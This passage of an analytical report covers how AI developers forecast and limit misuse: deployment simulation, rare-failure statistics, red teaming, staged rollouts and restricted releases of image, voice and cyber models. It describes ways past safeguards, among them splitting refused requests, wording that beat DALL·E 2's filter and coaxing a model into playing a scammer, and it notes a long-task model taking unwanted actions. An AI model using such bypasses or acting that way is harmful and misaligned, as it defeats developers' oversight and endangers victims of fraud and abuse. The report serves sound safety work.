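The choice of conversations seriously limits the method's ability to predict misuse. Williams and colleagues left out conversations with attached files because their software could not process them. A request to edit a photograph normally begins with an attachment, so this version of the method could not have predicted abuse of a photo editor. The researchers also excluded traffic from other companies' products built on OpenAI's models, and conversations whose users had not allowed OpenAI to use their data. Criminals who carefully hide their activity may be overrepresented among those users.

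The simulation also covers only one answer. A real user who gets a refusal may rephrase the request or divide it into harmless-looking parts, as the attackers who used Claude did. In preliminary experiments, longer simulations did not noticeably improve the forecasts, but those forecasts covered all users, most of whom presumably were not trying to get around a refusal.

Coding agents are harder to simulate because each command can change the computer on which the next one runs. Testing an agent on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent, so the researchers used another language model to imitate the computer's responses. They gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code, records of earlier commands and read-only access to network services. A judging model mistook the simulated version for the real one in 49.5% of comparisons, almost exactly the rate expected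 from guessing. But the roughly 120,000 recorded sessions came from OpenAI employees, so the experiment tested whether the simulation was realistic for ordinary work, not how an extortionist would use the agent.

Outsiders can use a less accurate version of the method. Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. This is accurate enough for a rough independent check, although an outsider would also need access to the new model.

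### Rare failures among many requests

A simulation can miss rare failures. If something happens once in 10 million conversations, a sample of one million has only about a 10% chance of including it, but with enough users it will still happen regularly. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), written mostly by researchers at Anthropic, describes a way to estimate such risks from a much smaller test.

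They use the fact that a model can answer the same request differently each time. A request that fails today may have a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful answer, while a slightly different one may have a one-in-ten-thousand chance. Jones and colleagues measure this chance for every request in the test, take the ten highest values, and calculate how the maximum should grow in a larger set. Their rule amounts to

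$$-\ln Q(n) = C\,n^{-k}$$

where *Q(n)* is the chance of a harmful answer that only one request in *n* reaches or exceeds, and *C* and *k* are constants that they estimate from the test.

As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose that the worst request in 100 has a chance of 10<sup>−6</sup>, and the worst in 1,000 has a chance of 10<sup>−4</sup>. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase, it will be about 2.67 for the worst request in 10,000 and 1.78 for the worst in 100,000, which is a chance of about 1 in 60. A developer who had tested only 1,000 requests, none of which seemed dangerous, could therefore expect to see a fairly effective one after release.

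Jones and colleagues tested the method with requests, written by another language model, for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That margin is wide, but the forecasts may still be accurate enough to distinguish a negligible risk from a serious one. Across a broader set of tests, the method underestimated the worst request's risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

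Even a small chance of a harmful answer adds up over many requests. If each of 100,000 requests has a 1-in-100,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is about 63%. This matters most for weapons, where a single answer may be enough to cause serious harm. In fraud, one extra phishing email makes little difference, so a developer needs to know the overall rate of harmful answers more than the worst case.

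### When a new button changes what people ask

Both measurement methods assume that future requests will resemble those in the test. Jones and colleagues did not study changes in the kinds of requests, and they note that real adversaries may adapt to the model. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence of robustness to "step-changes in model affordances". The forecasts may therefore fail when a product suddenly makes something new possible or easy.

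A little arithmetic shows why. The rate of harmful outputs, *R*, is

$$R = \sum_j f_j\, c_j$$

where *f<sub>j</sub>* is the share of all requests that are of type *j*, and *c<sub>j</sub>* is the share of those that get a harmful output. Deployment simulation measures *c* with the new model but takes *f* from the old conversations.

Suppose that 10 of every 100,000 requests to a chatbot ask it to undress someone in a photograph, and that the old model complies with 20% of them, producing 2 harmful pictures per 100,000 requests. The company trains a new model that complies with only 10%, so the simulation predicts 1 per 100,000. But the company also adds an edit button beside other people's photographs, as X did with Grok, and such requests rise to 2,000 per 100,000. The new model then produces 200 harmful pictures per 100,000 requests. The forecast is 200 times too low, even though the simulation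 measured the model's behaviour correctly. The number of victims could grow even faster than this rate if the button also increases the total number of requests.

This is consistent with the small errors that Williams and colleagues attribute to changes in users' requests, because they compared successive models in ChatGPT, where people mostly kept asking for the same kinds of help. Old conversations may contain a few early examples of a new abuse, and a simulation can then reveal the danger even if it badly underestimates the scale.

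Old tests can also miss new behaviour by the model itself. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that, during limited internal use, a model trained for very long tasks failed in ways that existing tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on those failures, and later restored limited access. The failures were unwanted actions by the model, not misuse, but they had a similar cause. Longer tasks gave the model opportunities that the earlier tests had not included.

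A developer that can't measure *f* before launch can still calculate how high it could safely be. For example, if the developer will accept at most 10 harmful pictures per 100,000 requests and the new model complies with 10% of abusive requests, those requests must stay below 100 per 100,000, or one in a thousand. The developer can use structured imagination to decide which requests to include in this calculation, and past incidents to see how common they became in similar products. Anyone who wants to launch the button would then have to explain why fewer than one request in a thousand would be abusive.

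## Red teaming before release

Forecasts based on old conversations can fail when a new feature changes what people ask for. Red teaming can catch some of the misuse those forecasts miss, because testers can try to do harm with the feature before it is released.

The term "red teaming" covers very different amounts of work. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reviewed industry cases and the research literature, and found it unclear what AI red teaming means and how it relates to the older practice in computer security, where a hired team simulates an attack. A 2023 US executive order defined it as structured testing to find flaws in an AI system, which describes almost any careful test. A company can therefore say it red-teamed a product after an afternoon's work or after four months with a hundred specialists. Feffer and colleagues think the method can be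 valuable, but argue that treating it as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater".

### From a list of harms to a repaired product

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI organises tests by outsiders. Staff first choose which harms to look for, based on what the new model may do better, past problems and expected uses. Ideally, they state for each harm who might do what to whom. For a photo editor, one hypothesis would be that strangers will sexualise pictures women have posted of themselves.

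The company then recruits people whose knowledge fits the list. OpenAI gave priority to fields such as natural science and computer security when testing its language model GPT-4, and looked more for experience with misinformation and bias when testing its image generator DALL·E 3. The testers receive a version of the product and record each request, the output, the type of harm and how serious they think it is.

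Staff compare these records with the company's rules. If no rule covers an output, they have to write one or decide that the output is acceptable. Engineers then fix the product, for example by training the model to refuse or by adding a filter, and somebody has to test it again. Because testers' time is expensive, OpenAI turns some of their findings into automated tests. For DALL·E 3, it used GPT-4 to write many variations on the testers' prompts, then checked whether the system refused them or rewrote them safely.

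Microsoft's red team calls repeated rounds of attack and repair "break-fix cycles". *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) recommends several rounds because a repair may introduce a new weakness.

### Where a transfer can escape

Testers can miss a harm because it isn't on their list of harms to test for. Sora 2's system card, for instance, left out videos of dead people. Open-ended instructions reduce this risk, and OpenAI often gives them when it wants testers to explore. But testers then have less time for each possibility, since they cover more of them in the same hours.

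The version that testers receive matters just as much. Ahmad and colleagues explain that testing an early model without safeguards can reveal new abilities, but that model behaves differently from the one customers will get. A later version may have filters but still lack the monitoring and account bans of the finished service. Only the released product fully matches what customers use, and by then the public has it too. Testers using Grok's image model in a private window would have found that it could undress people in images, but not that X would publish the result under the victim's own post.

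Testers may also differ from abusers. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that simple methods often work as well as mathematically sophisticated attacks, and sometimes better, so a team made up only of specialists could spend its time on attacks that few criminals would try. Testers also have to obey the law, so they can't work for a month on stolen access keys, as one activist who misused Claude did. And they lack some abusers' personal motives, such as wanting to humiliate a former partner.

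A small share of users can spend more time trying to abuse a product than testers spent examining it. Suppose, hypothetically, that 65 testers work 40 hours each, for a total of 2,600 hours. If the product has a million users and one in a thousand spends three hours trying to abuse it, those users spend 3,000 hours. Abusers can also share what works, and the company may change the product after testing ends.

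A company can also overrule a finding. At Microsoft, the red team only identifies risks, and the product teams are responsible for reducing them. This leaves the testers free to report bad news, but a product team with a launch date may decide to postpone the fix. Ahmad and colleagues, whose paper is mostly about the benefits of red teaming, conclude that it needs thresholds set by someone outside the company and a way to hold people accountable for the risks it uncovers. Otherwise the company can wait until it has seen the results to decide how much risk is acceptable.

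### DALL·E 2 and uploaded faces

OpenAI has used outside red teams for its major models since DALL·E 2, the image generator it previewed in April 2022. A Vox article reproduced by the AI Incident Database reports that the company invited 23 outside researchers to test it in February 2022. DALL·E 2 could draw pictures from text and also replace part of an existing picture, which is called *inpainting*. Ahmad and colleagues cite inpainting as an example of a new kind of interaction, for which human testers are especially useful because nobody yet knows what a good automated test would measure.

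One of the testers' main suggestions was to limit the first release to trusted users. OpenAI agreed and began with about 400 people. Testers also found a type of wording that got past the defences against sexually explicit images, and the company strengthened those defences before launch.

OpenAI set a much blunter limit on editing pictures of real people. To prevent deepfakes, its content policy, reprinted in *Mapping the Stochastic Penal Colony* (2026), prohibited uploads of all realistic faces, "even when the face belongs to you". OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* describes software that enforced this rule by rejecting such uploads and also rejected attempts to depict public figures.

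Under the ban, the filter only had to recognise a face, without having to check whether the person had consented. But the ban also stopped honest customers from retouching their own portraits.

OpenAI relaxed its limits on faces within months. During the preview, it let early users share realistic generated faces of people who don't exist, citing two new measures against deceptive images, Vice reported. In September it lifted the ban on uploading faces, saying it had built "new detection and response techniques" to stop misuse (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI lets DALL-E users upload and edit people's faces*, 2022). Customers still needed the consent of anyone in the picture, according to The Decoder.

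Unlike the ban, the new safeguards had to distinguish harmful edits from harmless ones, which is harder. They seem to have worked fairly well. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) notes that researchers later got some sexual content out of DALL·E 2, but finds no evidence that people used it at scale to make sexual images of particular individuals. Red teaming was only part of the reason. OpenAI had also removed explicit pictures from the training data, filtered prompts and finished images, and suspended suspicious accounts.

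People made such images with other software instead. In August 2022 the start-up Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, a comparable model that anyone could download, with a safety filter that users could switch off. In *OpenAI developed DALLE-2. Then StabilityAI made an open source copycat*, Casper, Christoffersen and Yew argue that OpenAI shares responsibility because it proved that such a model was possible and published many details of how it worked. They point out that OpenAI hardly considered imitators in its long risk report, although others had already copied its language model GPT-3.

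Whether OpenAI deserves that blame is debatable, and Casper and colleagues think that generators for offensive content were probably inevitable, but not so soon. Their criticism does identify a limit of red teaming, which is that testers who try to break DALL·E 2 can't discover that the worst abuse will happen in another company's product. Stable Diffusion had been out for about a month when OpenAI lifted its ban on faces, so the ban was already protecting fewer people than it had in April.

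### GPT-4o's voice mode

In 2024 OpenAI prepared to release a voice mode for ChatGPT based on GPT-4o, a model that takes in speech and answers in speech. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes tests by more than 100 people from outside the company, who came from 29 countries and together spoke 45 languages. They tested the model in four phases from early March to late June.

| Phase | Testers | What they tested |
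|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Early versions still in development, one exchange at a time |
| 2 | 30 | Versions with early safeguards, with longer conversations |
| 3 | 65 | Later versions with improved safeguards |
| 4 | 65 | Near-final versions in ChatGPT's iPhone app, in real time |

This design avoids several of the weaknesses described above. The early phases could reveal abilities that safeguards would later hide, and in the last phase testers used the product much as customers would. The list of harms included fraud and impersonation.

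OpenAI had already identified the danger of deliberate voice cloning in Voice Engine, its earlier speech generator. The GPT-4o system card gives the example of a user who uploads a clip of someone and asks for a speech in that person's voice. The tests also showed that on rare occasions GPT-4o imitated the user's own voice without being asked, which was less expected.

That was a malfunction, but it showed that the model could copy a voice it had just heard. Although the product had no voice-cloning feature, an abuser might have found a way to trigger this ability on purpose.

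OpenAI restricted the voice mode to preset voices it had created with voice actors. It trained the model to use only these voices and added a separate program that compares the model's voice with the approved one while the model speaks, and cuts off the answer if they don't match. In OpenAI's own tests, this program caught every meaningful deviation. About 4% of its alarms in English and 5% in other languages were false, so it sometimes ended conversations when nothing was wrong.

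The voice mode passes all four checks. OpenAI named the misuse, tested for it in the product, had a working safeguard at launch and left out a function that some customers would have liked. But OpenAI had two advantages over ElevenLabs. It had already studied voice cloning in Voice Engine, and its chatbot was still useful with only a few stock voices. ElevenLabs could not have limited users to stock voices without giving up one of its main products.

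### OpenAI's current rules for pictures

OpenAI still follows the more permissive approach to images that it adopted in September 2022, letting customers upload photographs of people but prohibiting certain results. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) lists political, sexual and otherwise sensitive deepfakes of real people among the prohibited images.

The system checks the request, the uploaded photo and the finished image. It also checks the photo and the request together for malicious edits, which could catch undressing requests that separate filters would miss.

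OpenAI tested the whole system with prompts designed to produce forbidden images. The main model showed the user a forbidden image in 1.09% of cases, compared with 1.64% for its predecessor, a difference small enough to be due to chance. For sexual content, the main model's rate was 0.52%. None of these percentages covers only sexual images of real people. OpenAI counts "compromising depictions of real people" in the same category as religious satire and attempts to evade the filters, where the main model failed 1.64% of the time.

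Failure rates like these also depend on what the developer divides by. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 reports that 3,112 hostile prompts led the previous version, in its standard mode, to generate 685 forbidden images. The filters caught 658 and missed 27. Those 27 images are 0.9% of all the prompts, which is how often a hostile prompt succeeded, but 3.9% of the forbidden images, which is how often the filters failed.

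### Microsoft's experience

By October 2024, Microsoft's red team had tested more than 100 products in over 80 operations. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise testers to start from the harm and work backwards to the ways somebody could cause it. They found that starting from a favourite attack is less likely to produce results that matter outside the laboratory.

Testing each product separately can miss a fraudulent use that depends on combining them. In one experiment, researchers persuaded a language model to play a scammer, mainly by assuring it that nobody would be hurt. They then connected it to ordinary speech-to-text and text-to-speech software, creating a system that could hold a fraudulent conversation aloud with no human caller. Each part had a harmless use. The experiment showed that somebody could build such a system, but did not measure how many people would believe it.

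Bullwinkel and colleagues also distinguish red teaming from a safety benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions. A benchmark makes it easy to compare models but measures only harms that somebody has already defined. Red teamers can find new harms, but they can't tell from one successful attack how often similar requests would work. Microsoft has built a free tool, PyRIT, that repeats attacks automatically to estimate how often they succeed.

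*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) goes further, arguing that red teaming has focused too much on technical flaws in models and neglected the wider systems of people and products around them. Bullwinkel and colleagues would agree with much of this, since one of their main recommendations is to test whole systems. But red teams normally define a whole system to include only the product. xAI could not have given testers a system that included Musk's bikini picture, which showed millions of people what Grok would do.

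### When testers fail to cause harm

Developers sometimes reason that if skilled testers can't cause harm with a product, less skilled outsiders can't either. This argument has some force, but it holds only if the testers are at least as capable and determined as the abusers, attempt the same kinds of harm, and face the same safeguards. Google DeepMind cautioned in 2025 that abusers may try much harder than the testers did.

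Suppose that testers make 3,000 attempts to misuse a feature and all of them fail. If the true success rate were one in a thousand, this would still happen about 5% of the time, so the testers can't confidently rule out that rate. At that rate, abusers who make 100,000 attempts can expect about 100 successes. This estimate assumes that they attack at random. Real abusers will repeat whatever worked for somebody else, so they would probably succeed more often.

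The argument is hard to check against later abuse. When testers find a weakness and engineers fix it, nobody abuses it, and the record looks the same as if the weakness had never mattered. DALL·E 2's modest record of abuse could mean that its testers found the right problems, or that most would-be abusers had moved to Stable Diffusion. A fair comparison would have to focus on weaknesses that testers found but the developer didn't fix, and developers have the least reason to publish those.

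Red teaming is also a poor guide to how common an abuse will become, as the deployment simulation study found. It is better at showing whether the abuse is possible and how much effort it takes.

### Turning effort into an estimate of risk

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for a hypothetical AI assistant that could help beginners cause large-scale harm. It uses the time testers need to get past the safeguards to estimate how many real abusers would give up.

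Specialists first write a set of harmful requests that represents what an abuser would need. Testers then try to get the assistant to fulfil them, and the developer records how much time each tester spends and how many requests succeed. To make the testers at least as determined as a novice abuser, the developer pays them large sums for success and gives them no stake in the company.

Account bans would interrupt this work, so the developer measures them separately. It lets testers keep their accounts but tells them when they would have been banned, and it adds the time a second team needed to open a new account.

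The estimated yearly harm is

$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt$$

Here *a* is the number of people who make an attempt each year, *D* the damage from one success, *p(t)* the chance of succeeding after spending time *t*, and *f(t)* describes how long people are willing to spend. Safeguards change *p*. If *E* is the extra time needed to get past them, then

$$p_{\text{with safeguards}}(t + E) = p_{\text{without safeguards}}(t)$$

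The abuser can still reach the same chance of success, but it takes longer, and some people will stop before they get there.

In a hypothetical example, a hundred people a year attempt a long extortion campaign, and testers find that getting past the safeguards doubles the time a campaign takes. Someone who spends 40 days on it then has the same chance of succeeding as they would have had in 20 days without safeguards.

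| Days before giving up | People | Chance with no assistant | Chance with assistant, no safeguards | Chance with assistant and safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 1% | 5% | 1% |
| 40 | 30 | 2% | 20% | 5% |
| 80 | 10 | 10% | 40% | 20% |
| Expected successes a year | | 2.2 | 13.0 | 4.1 |

The assistant would add 10.8 successful campaigns a year without safeguards and 1.9 with them. If each campaign does $1 million of damage, the added damage with safeguards is $1.9 million a year, which the developer can compare with a limit it set beforehand. If the figure is above the limit, the developer has a definite reason to improve the safeguards or delay the release, and it is harder for anyone to quietly overrule the finding when it includes a number.

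Clymer and colleagues propose that testers keep working after launch, because outsiders may discover and share a method that defeats every safeguard at once. In one of their simulations, risk took three months to pass the limit after such a discovery, so a developer who could repair the product or restrict access within one month would have time to act.

They describe their formula as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, and acknowledge that the argument is hard to make where a few requests can do significant harm, as is true of much of the abuse in this report. A fake nude takes one request, and a cloned voice may take one recording and a ticked box. By the time a developer responds, the victim's colleagues have seen the picture. The model also assumes a fixed number of attempts a year, but a new button can multiply them. The model fits a criminal who spends weeks with a coding agent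 much better.

For quick frauds, a developer could use the testers' time in the cost condition. In the earlier invented example, a safeguard made the fraud unprofitable if it added more than $7 to each attempt. At the $50 an hour assumed there, $7 pays for a little over eight minutes. If skilled testers need half an hour to get past a consent check and must repeat the work for every victim, the fraud no longer pays. But if they find a trick in half an hour that works on every later attempt, the added cost is a single $25, which a fraudster making $7 an attempt recovers on the fourth attempt.

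## Staged rollout and what a small release can reveal

Red teamers stand in for the public before a launch, while a staged rollout involves real users. The developer gives some people access, reviews what happened and then admits more. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explained why OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 this way. The company would learn from each stage before deciding on the next, and the delay would give other people time to prepare, for instance by studying how to detect machine-written text.

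A staged rollout can show a developer how people will misuse a feature only if the early users resemble the later ones, including the dishonest ones. It can also give others time to prepare. That requires hardly any users, but somebody has to know what is coming and act on it before a similar product reaches everyone.

### What a developer can hold back

| What grows from stage to stage | Example | What an early stage leaves out |
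|---|---|---|
| Audience | Selected partners before paying customers | Most people with a reason to abuse the feature |
| Functions | Preset voices before copied ones | The function most useful to abusers |
| Model size | Four versions of GPT-2, smallest first | The abilities of the largest model |
| Access to the model | A hosted service before published weights | What people do once they can alter the model |

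*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that release stages have no standard length, and that substantial research into social effects can take weeks, months or years.

Unlike the other steps, publishing the weights can't be reversed, because the developer can't withdraw the copies. It can repair or switch off a hosted service at any time. In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to suspend access to two hosted models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary, but Anthropic was able to carry it out. A similar order could not have recalled the weights of Stable Diffusion. Stability AI had meant to offer that image generator as a hosted service first, but somebody leaked the weights after 12 days.

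### GPT-2

GPT-2 writes a plausible continuation of a passage of text. OpenAI feared that people would use it to invent news stories, impersonate others in emails and automate abusive posts, so it released the model in stages over nine months in 2019. The table gives each version's size in parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and its score in a Cornell University survey that asked people how credible the text was.

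| Released | Parameters | Credibility out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Not given |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The small difference between the last two scores made OpenAI more willing to release the largest model. Comparing each release with the previous one can make every step look harmless, although here the whole rise from May to November was less than one point.

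OpenAI also watched public forums with a history of disinformation and organised hate. Solaiman and colleagues report that people there discussed misusing GPT-2, mostly after the press coverage in February and less by May. They showed little technical understanding. The team found a few explicit plans, but no sign that anybody was carrying them out. In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", and acknowledged that it could not see every threat. Governments and well-organised criminals don't usually plan in public, and OpenAI knew that several governments had experimented with the model.

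Researchers at the Middlebury Institute, one of four partners with early access, showed that GPT-2 could produce propaganda for four ideologies after extra training. OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95% of the largest model's text, a rate the company considered too low to rely on alone. If 100 of 10,000 posts were machine-written and the detector also correctly classified 95% of the human posts, it would flag 95 machine-written posts and 495 human ones.

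People disagreed from the start about whether OpenAI needed to delay the full release of GPT-2. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) described a largely negative reaction among academics who work on language software. Critics called the model nothing special and accused OpenAI of seeking media hype. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reported that other researchers considered the delay a smart precaution.

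The absence of visible misuse is what one would expect if the model was never dangerous, but also if the smaller versions were too weak to be worth abusing. Staging the release sacrificed little, since GPT-2 was a research model with no paying customers and researchers could use the smaller versions in the meantime. But it probably prevented little. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and that month a group at Brown University published its own version, partly to show that replication was feasible.

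The feared misuse did eventually happen, with models better than GPT-2. The forecast by Solaiman and colleagues has proved more accurate than the fear about GPT-2 itself. They expected that somebody would build an easy public service for generating text and that unskilled people could then abuse it, but they could not predict when.

OpenAI published the weights at every stage, so abusers could try a weak version of GPT-2 from the first day. Most later rollouts have instead given the full product to a few trusted people. Abusers then can't reach it at all, which makes the absence of abuse even harder to interpret.

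### What a pilot of 1,000 users can show

Suppose that a share *r* of all users would misuse a feature if they had it. If a developer picks *n* users at random for a pilot, then

$$P(\text{no misuser in the pilot}) = (1-r)^n$$

If one user in 10,000 would misuse a feature, a pilot with 1,000 users has about a 90% chance (0.9999<sup>1000</sup>) of including no one who would misuse it, so the developer would probably see no abuse, however carefully it looked. If ten million people used the feature after launch, about 1,000 would misuse it.

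Releasing only to trusted partners makes it even more likely that the developer will see no misuse. If vetting keeps out nine in ten would-be misusers, the chance of seeing none rises to 99%. Partners also know the developer is watching them, and most have a business relationship to protect.

A clean pilot, in which nobody misuses the feature, is only weak evidence that nobody will misuse it after release. If a developer starts out thinking it equally likely that one user in 10,000 would misuse the feature and that nobody would, a clean pilot of 1,000 typical users lowers the probability of misuse from 50% to 47.5%. With vetted partners, it falls to 49.7%.

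The developer would need about 30,000 typical users to have a 95% chance of including even one misuser. If its monitoring detects only half of misusers, it would need about 60,000 to have the same chance of detecting one. The calculation also assumes that *r* stays the same after launch. On X, the number of people asking Grok to undress someone depended heavily on what they had just seen others do, and users in a closed pilot would not see a crowd making such requests.

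A small pilot is much better at finding ordinary faults. An error that affects one user in a hundred is almost certain to appear among 1,000 people. If a consent check wrongly rejects 2% of honest customers, about 20 of them will run into it, and the developer can fix the check before releasing it to a million people. The pilot can also show whether the logs are good enough to trace a recording to an account, and whether moderators can keep up with the volume. To learn whether a safeguard stops abuse, however, the developer has to bring in red teamers to attack it.

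*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford University, proposes that a neutral board choose the early users. This would bring in a wider range of uses, and participants would be less afraid of losing access if they reported embarrassing results. The board would still be unlikely to recruit fraudsters. A developer that wants to observe attempted abuse could instead admit people at random from a public waiting list, with strict limits on how much each can generate. Some of them might harm somebody, a risk the developer has to accept to learn about abuse from real users.

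### Voice Engine and Custom Voices

In late 2022, OpenAI built Voice Engine, a model that copies a voice from a 15-second recording. OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) describes how the company first limited what the model could do and then who could use it. In September 2023, OpenAI used the model to let ChatGPT speak, but only in voices made from recordings of professional actors. In November, it gave outside developers six preset voices. It then let a small group of partners test copied voices, a preview it announced in March 2024.

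OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) describes how partners used the company's voice-cloning tool. For example, an education company recorded lessons with it, and doctors restored the voice of a young patient with a brain tumour using audio from a school project video. The partners had to get explicit consent from every speaker and tell listeners that the voice was artificial. OpenAI added a watermark and monitored use.

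The partners also had to agree not to let individual users create their own voices. That was a sensible protection, but it kept the function that people had abused at ElevenLabs out of the test. The preview could show that voice copying was useful to hospitals and teachers, and how well the watermark worked, but not what strangers would do if they could upload recordings themselves.

OpenAI now sells the function as Custom Voices. *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) announced broader access in December 2025, but only for "eligible customers", who had to contact OpenAI's sales staff. This restriction still applied in autumn 2026, almost four years after OpenAI built the model. According to OpenAI's instructions for developers, the speaker must read a set sentence of consent, and the system rejects the request if the words differ or the voice doesn't match the sample.

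This check is stricter than a tick-box, but because the sentence is fixed and public, someone could have a voice clone from another service read it. A fraudster would also have to get past the sales staff, which is probably the greater obstacle. In 2024 OpenAI named two conditions for a broad launch: a check that the speaker is knowingly taking part, and a list of prominent voices that nobody may copy. The instructions describe the check but not the list.

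Any developer using OpenAI's tools can create a voice from a written description, such as "a warm adult voice", without a consent recording. OpenAI still restricts the function that needs a real person's voice. Its rules prohibit asking for a named person's voice, but a description could still produce a voice that resembles a real person's.

### Whether restraint matters when others sell the same thing

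ElevenLabs had let anyone clone a voice since January 2023, 14 months before OpenAI announced its preview. The Biden robocall also came before the preview, so OpenAI's caution could not have prevented it. That caution is also unlikely to have stopped any professional fraudster willing to look briefly for another service.

Like MyHeritage's decision to leave speech out of Deep Nostalgia, the restriction may still have stopped casual abusers, who don't go looking for another tool. This argument for restraint is strongest for companies with a very large audience, such as OpenAI, even when a small competitor already sells the same thing.

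A developer can give others time to prepare only until someone else releases a comparable product. The preview came too late for that, because one was already available. OpenAI's warnings might still have been useful. It had shown the technology to policymakers from the summer of 2023, and in March 2024 it urged banks to stop accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity. In June it repeated that advice as a goal but reported no progress.

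Microsoft's VASA-1 had a better chance of providing a head start. *VASA-1* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) described a system that turns one photograph and a speech recording into a video of a talking face, fast enough for a live call on a desktop computer with a single graphics card. The researchers acknowledged that people could use it for impersonation and reported 97.8% accuracy for a detector trained to recognise VASA-1's own videos. Microsoft withheld the system, so it had no pilot from which to learn about misuse.

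Microsoft withheld the finished VASA-1 model, but its paper explains the method in detail, and training took only about ten days on modest equipment. Even with a tenth of the training data, the system matched lips to speech better than the three earlier systems in the comparison. A competent group could therefore build something similar. *JoyVASA* (2024), which cites Microsoft's work, presented another system for animating portraits from speech seven months after the VASA-1 paper. It may owe little to VASA-1, since other teams were already publishing comparable work when Microsoft's paper appeared. Either way, withholding the model kept it from people who needed a ready-made tool, but delayed skilled people much less.

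Companies can relax their safeguards to match a careless rival, which GovAI objected to, but developers can also copy each other's caution. After OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington did the same with their own text generator, and Hugging Face held back its larger conversational model. Waiting was probably easier for these groups because they had little to sell in 2019. ElevenLabs would have given up much more by waiting, because the feature it would have delayed was its main product.

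### The restricted releases of 2026

The largest recent experiment with restricted access involves a model that can find and exploit flaws in software. In April 2026 Anthropic gave this new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to about 50 organisations that maintain important software, under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their code before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, explains that no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model.

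The dispute about GPT-2 returned with Claude Mythos Preview. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* said the caution might be justified but saw "elements of a publicity stunt". The case for caution was much stronger than it had been for GPT-2, because people had already used weaker Claude models for extortion and espionage, and Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the British AI Security Institute's simulated networks.

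In June Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations to Project Glasswing, including power, water and healthcare providers. Studying such a group would reveal almost nothing about misuse, since its members are unlikely to use a model for extortion. Glasswing was intended almost entirely to give them time to prepare before similar models became more widely available. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

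OpenAI's GPT-5.6 also began with a restricted release, but at the government's request. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that officials wanted only approved partners to have it at first. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* reported that OpenAI complied but objected that such limits keep the best tools from network defenders and others.

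The Commerce Department's testing centre then examined the model, and Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that the public launch would be on 9 July. Two weeks may be enough for extra tests, but defenders could do little in that time. Anthropic estimates that developers need two weeks on average to fix a single serious flaw found by Mythos Preview.

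It is hard to judge what the tests contributed. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, reports that the government finalised its rules for such models in August without publishing them. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions* (Lawfare, October) that it was still unclear even which models the rules cover. Outsiders therefore can't tell what test result would have kept GPT-5.6 restricted.

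### What defenders did with the time

Some defenders clearly benefited. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model. Most of the first partners each found hundreds of serious flaws within a month.

Open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, did worse. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down because they could not keep up. Anthropic publishes a ledger of its open-source findings, which the security company VulnCheck has followed. The September figures come from Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), and the later ones from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

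| Open-source findings | Early September 2026 | Early November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported by Anthropic as found | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Made public | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Marked as fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
| Duplicates | 2 | 1,654 |

In two months Anthropic added almost 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. The 217 fixes are a tiny share of the nearly 38,000 findings, as VulnCheck points out, but maintainers can't fix a flaw that nobody has reported to them. The fixes equal about 3% of the findings that Anthropic had made public, which is still low, although Anthropic acknowledges that it misses some fixes that maintainers don't announce.

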